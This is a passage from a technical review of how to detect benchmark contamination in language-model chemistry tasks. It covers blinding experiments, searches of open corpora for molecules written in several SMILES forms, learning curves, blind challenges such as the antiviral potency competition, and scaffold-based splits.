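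Molecular weight shows more clearly how transforming target values can make a task harder. Joe, Song and Chang (2026) tested seven language models on 56 transformed tasks in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*. The models predicted ordinary molecular weight almost perfectly, using what the researchers call shortcut cues, but did worse after nonlinear transformations. Conventional machine-learning methods declined less and overtook them.

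A model can calculate a molecular weight by adding up the weights of the atoms. If the researcher asks for a nonlinear function of that weight instead, the model also has to work out the function from the examples, so its score can fall even if it memorised no benchmark values. The same objection applies to any blinding test in which researchers treat a fall in score as evidence of leakage.

Calling the ESOL result robust and the Lipophilicity result a collapse overstates the difference between them. Correlation makes ESOL look stable and Lipophilicity look fragile, partly because the ESOL correlation starts near 1. The error left after the best straight-line correction is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this error, as a fraction of the spread in the values, rises from 0.28 to 0.37 on ESOL and from 0.69 to 0.94 on Lipophilicity. The relative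 increases are similar, at about 31% and 35%, though the absolute increase is much larger on Lipophilicity.

### When hiding knowledge helps

The rise on QM7 suggests that $M$ can be large. Busch and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash had learned incorrect information about the property, and that blinding stopped this from interfering with its use of the examples. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a similar finding in finance, where anonymised headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, apparently because general knowledge about the companies interfered with the forecasts.

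The number format could account for much of Flash's gain on QM7, though hiding the property may also have helped. Rescaling replaces QM7's large negative values with numbers from 0 to 100. Flash had already gained 0.37 at level 4, where it could still read the names and SMILES, and GPT-5 did much worse with the original values than with the rescaled ones. Even after the gain, Flash's 0.44 was less than half the character-count regression's 0.90. A signed correlation would also be more informative than its size alone, because a model that ranked the molecules in exactly the wrong order would otherwise look perfect.

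The researchers found a second possible sign of conflicting knowledge. Models given 60 examples did worse than models given none in 19 of the 27 combinations, and usually recovered with 1,000. But models given no examples were told the dataset's name and asked directly for a value, whereas models given 60 had to use a weighted average of similar molecules. The test molecules also differed. The 60 examples may have conflicted with a model's knowledge, or the instructions may have stopped it from applying useful knowledge.

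A failure under heavy blinding can be equally ambiguous. Lopez-Lira and colleagues require that the model still show measurable skill on the masked task. If it doesn't, nobody can tell whether it lacks the skill or the masking removed information it needed. On Lipophilicity, Gemini 2.5 Pro's level-6 interval excludes zero, so some skill survived and the remaining 0.35 is meaningful, but this doesn't explain the 0.37 drop.

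Blinding a second set of lipophilicity measurements, which the model cannot have seen, would better explain the drop in score. If the molecules were similar, both sets would require about the same knowledge and the disguise would be about equally difficult. If the score fell by 0.37 on the published values and by 0.35 on the new ones, recall of the published values would explain very little of the drop. If it fell by only 0.10 on the new ones, leakage would be the likely reason for the 0.27 difference.

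## Searching training corpora and testing on unseen molecules

A blinding test is easier to interpret when researchers can repeat it on data that the model wasn't trained on, but outsiders don't know what a commercial model's training data contain. As a stand-in, they can search open corpora, the public collections of text that some developers train on. They can also test the model on molecules or measurements that became public only after its training ended.

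### Searching for a molecule in several spellings

A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, so a search for one of them can miss copies that use another. In their October study, Busch and colleagues searched for each benchmark molecule in four forms:

- the SMILES string exactly as the benchmark file prints it
- the canonical SMILES, a standard spelling that the open-source program RDKit computes from the structure
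- the canonical SMILES without stereochemistry, the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms
- the InChIKey, the structure code that also helps researchers find duplicates in their own data

The search covered seven corpora, including C4, The Pile, Dolma and the training data of the open model OLMo 2. For ESOL, the search terms also included the compounds' names.

The four forms still miss some mentions of a molecule, because other chemistry programs have their own canonical spellings and many texts use only a common name. Busch and colleagues also left out strings of fewer than eight characters, presumably because a string like ethanol's `CCO` appears by chance in ordinary text. That excluded 94 of the 7,847 molecules, including 14 of ESOL's 150 test molecules. These molecules are small and often very common, so a model is especially likely to have learned their properties.

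A search can overcount too. Benzene's `c1ccccc1` is part of phenol's `Oc1ccccc1`, so a match for benzene may come from a text about phenol. A researcher can avoid this by requiring a space, comma or line break on each side of the string.

### What a match shows

The corpus with the most matches contained 44 of the 136 searchable ESOL test molecules (32.4%). For lipophilicity, BACE-1 and the antiviral potencies, Busch and colleagues rejected every candidate that the search found, so none of the final test molecules appeared in any corpus. They rejected 20 of the first 170 lipophilicity candidates, about 12%, and none for the other two datasets. They didn't filter ESOL, so its 32.4% should be compared with the roughly 12% for lipophilicity, not with zero.

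The absence of the antiviral compounds from the corpora is weak evidence that current models haven't memorised their potencies, because the measurements came out in early 2025 and most of the corpora are older. The main evidence is the recall screen, which flagged none of the seven.

Finding a molecule in a corpus doesn't show that its measured value was also there. If a corpus contained the complete ESOL file, a search for the file's SMILES strings should find nearly all of the test molecules. Even the corpus with the most matches had only a third of them, so many of the matches probably come from other pages and datasets, which may contain nothing about solubility.

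*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes the same problem for 44,000 questions from general benchmarks. The researchers looked for the longest stretch of text that each question shared with the training data. Most questions had no significant overlap. Some had a great deal, especially in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But it wasn't always clear whether the shared text revealed the answer, because the training data can contain a passage without the question that a benchmark designer later wrote about it.

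A more informative search would look for the molecule close to its published value, for example within a line or two. As a control, the researcher could count how often another molecule's value appears within the same distance of the original molecule, since a short number will sometimes be there by chance, particularly in a long table.

Absence from the open corpora proves even less about a commercial model. Together, the seven models in the October study reproduced the published values of 63 ESOL test molecules. The best-matching corpus contains the SMILES strings of only 44 test molecules, so it lacks those of at least 19 of the 63. Chance would account for fewer than ten of the 63 matches. The models may have learned the rest from private data, another corpus or text that uses only the molecules' names.

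OLMo 2 is the only one of these models whose developers published its training data. For the others, Busch and colleagues explain, the search measures how widely a string has spread on the open web. Finding many molecules is therefore a useful warning, but a model may have been trained on molecules that the search didn't find. The lipophilicity and BACE-1 measurements, for example, come from ChEMBL, a public database of bioactive compounds, so a commercial model could have been trained on them in a form that the search didn't cover.

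### Learning curves on seen and unseen data

Leakage can also reduce how much a model gains from solved examples in the prompt, because a model that has memorised the answers has little left to learn. A model that has to learn a property from the examples should improve as it gets more of them. A learning curve shows how much a model improves by plotting its error against the number of examples.

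On ESOL, as the number of examples rose from 30 to 976, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error stayed near 0.30 while TabPFN's fell from 0.97 to 0.51, so the examples contained useful information. On the three clean datasets, every language model in the study by Busch and colleagues improved by 8% to 37% between 30 examples and the largest number available.

The contrast suggests that the models relied on stored knowledge for ESOL, but it doesn't show that they were reproducing memorised values. GLM 5.3 Flash, the only model that the recall screen didn't flag on ESOL, also barely improved with more examples, with an error of 0.74 for 30 examples and 0.73 for 976. A lower error was possible, since TabPFN reached 0.51, and GLM 5.3 Flash did learn from examples on the clean datasets. The most likely explanation is that it relied on its general knowledge of solubility more than on the examples.

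A short calculation shows why verbatim recall alone can't flatten a curve. Suppose a model recalls a share $r$ of the values exactly, however many examples it gets, and has a typical error of $e(N)$ on the rest after $N$ examples. Its overall error is

$$E(N) = \sqrt{1-r}\;e(N).$$

The first factor lowers the whole curve but doesn't change the percentage improvement. Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37.2% of the values, which would lower its error by about 21% at every point. If it had learned normally on the other molecules, its error would still have fallen by the same percentage as without recall. The flat curve therefore means it gained little from the examples on those molecules either, perhaps because it remembered their approximate values or knew enough about solubility in general.

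By the same formula, a model could have memorised a fifth of a dataset and still produce a curve that falls at the normal rate as it sees more examples. The 8% to 37% improvements on the clean datasets are evidence that the models were learning something from the prompt, but they don't rule out partial memorisation.

A curve can also flatten because the model's error is already as low as the uncertainty of the measurements allows, or because the model makes poor use of a long prompt. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra barely improved on BACE-1 with up to 120 examples, although the recall screen was clean. A model can also have strong prior knowledge without recalling the data. With no examples, the models' answers on the clean datasets had rank correlations with the measurements ranging from 0.09 to 0.83, depending on the model and dataset.

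A researcher should therefore plot a baseline without a language model next to the language model's curve, and repeat the comparison with different examples. Busch and colleagues used three random draws for sets of up to 120 examples but only one for larger sets, so a small difference between two points at those larger sizes could come from which examples were drawn.

### Audits by developers who train their own models

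Developers can search their own training data directly. *RetroDFM-R*'s developers, who built it on the open model Qwen3-8B, removed every reaction that made a USPTO test product. They also removed any matching molecule from the PubChem data they used to teach the model names and fragments.

Removing the PubChem molecules matters because leakage can cross from one task to another. *PRESTO* (2024) reports that in Mol-Instructions, a widely used collection of chemistry tasks, 72 retrosynthesis reactions appeared in both the training and test sets once the SMILES strings were converted to canonical form. Another 884 reactions in the training set for reagent prediction were identical to test reactions for retrosynthesis. A developer who trained one model on all the tasks but checked for overlap within each task separately would miss those 884.

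*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar filter for a model called SciReasoner. Its developers removed all reactions with a USPTO-50k test product from the corpus for pre-training, the broad first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. How well such a filter works depends on its matching rule. A filter that compares canonical SMILES can still keep reactions that produce a stereoisomer or a salt of a test product, and their recorded reactants may be almost the same as those in the test set.

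In *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding*, Jing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared text instead of products. Their system, EDT-Former, adds a trainable connector between a molecule's graph and the open language model Llama 3.1. They looked for shared runs of 13 characters, found an overlap below 5%, and retested the system without the overlapping molecules.

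Character overlap is a reasonable test for ordinary prose but a crude one for SMILES. The common fragment `NC(=O)c1ccccc1` has 14 characters, so a 13-character search could match two otherwise unrelated molecules that both contain it. The search could also miss two strings for the same molecule. `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` and `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` both represent aspirin but share no run longer than five characters, whereas comparing their canonical SMILES or InChIKeys would match them.

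Neither audit covers the data used to train the base model. Qwen3-8B's pre-training data may have included the USPTO patents, and Llama 3.1's may have included pages about the molecules in EDT-Former's benchmarks. The RetroDFM-R researchers report that Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on USPTO-50k before they trained it, so it couldn't reproduce the answers when prompted. This is evidence against memorisation, but it isn't conclusive, because Kotawala's small model had stored values that it didn't output when prompted, and further chemistry training could make such knowledge usable.

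Jing and colleagues left Llama 3.1's internal weights unchanged in EDT-Former, so plain Llama 3.1 is a natural baseline with the same pre-training. On a test of predicting whether compounds cross the blood-brain barrier, plain Llama scored 55.64% and EDT-Former scored 72.48%. This comparison partly controls for leakage, because some of the effect of any leakage in Llama would raise both scores equally and cancel out of the gain. But EDT-Former's connector might also help Llama identify a molecule and retrieve facts that it couldn't retrieve from the SMILES string, in which case the gain would still include leakage.

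### A blind challenge

The cleanest way to avoid leakage is to test a model before the answers are public. In a blind challenge, the organisers publish the test molecules and release the measurements only after entrants have submitted predictions. The antiviral competition worked roughly like this. The organisers announced it in December 2024, released training data the next month, and published the full set of 1,006 potencies on 28 March 2025. Before that date, no entrant's language model could have learned the hidden values from public text.

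Busch and colleagues used the same data after the answers were public, so their study wasn't blind, but it still gives some idea of how language models do on less familiar measurements. The table compares the models' typical errors when given 30 solved examples, averaged over three draws. "Clear" means the 95% interval for the model's lead over TabPFN excludes zero.

| Dataset | Sonnet 5.5's lead over TabPFN | Language models with a clear lead |
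|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | 0.50 (0.41–0.60) | 6 of 7 |
| BACE-1 | 0.23 (0.13–0.34) | 3 of 7 |
| Antiviral potency | 0.10 (0.03–0.18) | 1 of 7 |

The language models' lead was smallest on the newest data, as expected if it came from their training text, whether from general chemistry or particular values. But the datasets also cover different properties, and chemists have written far more about lipophilicity than about inhibitors of one viral enzyme. A fairer comparison would use new lipophilicity measurements, so that only the novelty of the data changed.

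### A hundred new targets for retrosynthesis

*When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) introduces URSA-expert-2026, a set of 100 new molecules for testing retrosynthesis. Software generated the molecules as possible inhibitors of new drug targets. Expert chemists then worked out a plausible route to each from purchasable starting materials, with references for the reactions. None of the molecules appears in public reaction datasets.

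Nobody had recorded a reaction for these molecules, so the researchers couldn't score proposals by exact match. They wrote a program called ChemCensor that looks for precedents in 1.4 million patent reactions. For each proposal, it identifies the atoms and bonds that change and the functional groups that must stay unchanged. It then checks whether the same change has been reported and whether it has worked with those groups present. The score runs from 0 for no precedent to 5 for a close one.

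Each model made 15 proposals per target. The table gives the best score for each target, averaged over all targets. C3LM is the researchers' own model. The version shown here was trained only on reactions they generated from about 3,000 expert-written rules.

| Model | USPTO-50k test set | New molecules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 2.05 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.38 | 1.48 | 1.90 |
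| RetroDFM-R | 4.36 | 1.53 | 2.83 |
| C3LM | 3.10 | 1.86 | 1.24 |

Claude's fall of 1.90 points is not a reliable measure of leakage, because much of the drop must have other causes, such as more difficult molecules. RetroDFM-R fell by much more, although its developers had removed the test products from the data they added. C3LM also fell, and its developers had removed test items from its training data.

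The scoring probably contributes too. ChemCensor's precedents come from the same patent collection as USPTO-50k, so they probably include the recorded reactions for the old test products. A proposal that repeats one of those reactions has an exact precedent, while even an excellent proposal for a new molecule has to rely on reactions of similar compounds.

Comparing the gaps between models doesn't show whether leakage raised Claude's score either. Leakage in Claude would make it lose ground to other models on the new molecules. It gained ground on RetroDFM-R, going from 0.98 points behind on the old test set to 0.05 behind on the new molecules, but lost ground to C3LM, going from 0.28 ahead to 0.38 behind. Neither reference model is neutral. RetroDFM-R trained mainly on patent reactions and may perform poorly on anything else. Some of C3LM's training molecules came from the same company's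 generative software as the new test molecules, which could have given it an advantage.

The set's small size adds uncertainty. For a score between 0 and 5 with an average of $\mu$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(5-\mu)}$. For Claude's 1.48 that limit is 2.28, so with 100 molecules the 95% interval could extend 0.45 points either side. The real interval is probably narrower, and comparing models on the same molecules would be more precise, but a difference of 0.05 is too small to show which of two models is better.

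URSA-expert-2026 is still useful for its main purpose, testing whether a model's proposals hold up on new drug-like molecules. The table supports Zagribelnyy and colleagues' conclusion that a good score on USPTO-50k doesn't reliably carry over to such molecules, but it can't show how much of the USPTO-50k score was due to leakage.

### Unseen molecules with familiar relatives

A molecule can be new and still differ by only one atom from a well-known one. Chemists usually measure the similarity of two molecules by listing the structural features of each and calculating the Tanimoto similarity,

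$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. It ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for molecules whose listed features are identical.

*Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) shows that a benchmark's training and validation sets can share many similar molecules. LIT-PCBA tests whether software can pick out compounds that act on a given protein. For ALDH1, one of its 15 proteins, the audit found 323 pairs of active compounds, one in the training set and one in the validation set, with a similarity of at least 0.6. Many pairs were above 0.9. Across the benchmark, 2,491 inactive compounds appeared in both sets, which a simple duplicate check would have caught.

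The leakage $L$ compares the real model with a hypothetical one trained without the test items. The hypothetical model's training data would still include related molecules, so any accuracy gained from them doesn't count as leakage under this definition. But a chemist who wants predictions for an entirely new class of compounds would be wrong to expect the same accuracy.

One remedy is to report results separately for molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds. A scaffold is a molecule's rings and the atoms that link them, without the side chains. *Solvent* (2026), which plans multi-step syntheses, removed overlap with its four benchmarks at every training stage and then checked which targets had scaffolds absent from the training data. This was true of 81.49% of the targets that had a scaffold, and the model succeeded on 60.26% of those targets.

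Success on targets with new scaffolds is a stronger result than success on targets that weren't duplicates. But replacing one carbon in a ring with nitrogen makes a new scaffold, so some of these targets may still have very close relatives in the training data. Reporting each target's similarity to training compounds, as well as whether its scaffold is new, would help identify them. For a commercial model, researchers don't have the training set, so they can only measure similarity to compounds in public databases.

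The examples in the prompt can also include close relatives of the test molecules. Busch and colleagues split their datasets at random, so test molecules could share scaffolds with the examples. On the clean datasets, the language models' errors correlated only weakly with similarity to the nearest example (median −0.21 with 30 examples and −0.12 with the largest number). Close relatives in the prompt therefore explain little of these models' accuracy, though relatives in their pre-training data might explain more.

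### How an unseen test expires

A test set is unseen only for models trained before it was published. The antiviral potencies were a good blind test in early 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them. Anyone who reuses such a set should report when the data came out and when the model's training ended, if the company gives a date. They should also record the date of the test, because companies sometimes change the model behind a service without notice.

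A laboratory's own unpublished measurements avoid the problem until someone sends them to a commercial service. A prompt with solved examples gives the company both the molecules and their measured values, and a single prompt in the October study contained up to 1,000 examples. The company's terms determine whether it may keep the data or train on it. A careful researcher would read those terms first, use public or less valuable data for the examples, and hold back some of the private data for testing later models.

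URSA-expert-2026 should last somewhat longer, because its targets have no single recorded answer for a model to memorise. But developers can still train a model to score well. When Zagribelnyy and colleagues used ChemCensor's score as a reward in training, the score for the best proposals from a version of C3LM rose from 1.73 to 2.03 on the new molecules, while the average over its ten highest-ranked different proposals fell from 0.53 to 0.46. A follow-up, *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis*, also rewards high ChemCensor scores and reports the best results so far on the same 100 molecules. In both cases the score is no longer independent of the training, even though no answers have leaked.

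Questions that a program can answer are easier to replace. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose answers can be computed from a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them, such as how many rings it has. It presents this as an alternative to benchmarks that take their answers from the literature and so "risk leakage or bias". If a model's developers train on the published questions, a researcher can pick new molecules and compute new answers with almost no effort.

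The molecules still need to be unfamiliar, because a model may have read a database entry that lists the number of rings in aspirin. These questions also test only whether a model can read a structure. No program can compute a compound's measured solubility or the reactants that a chemist used, so a model that counts rings perfectly could still get its ESOL score from memorised values.
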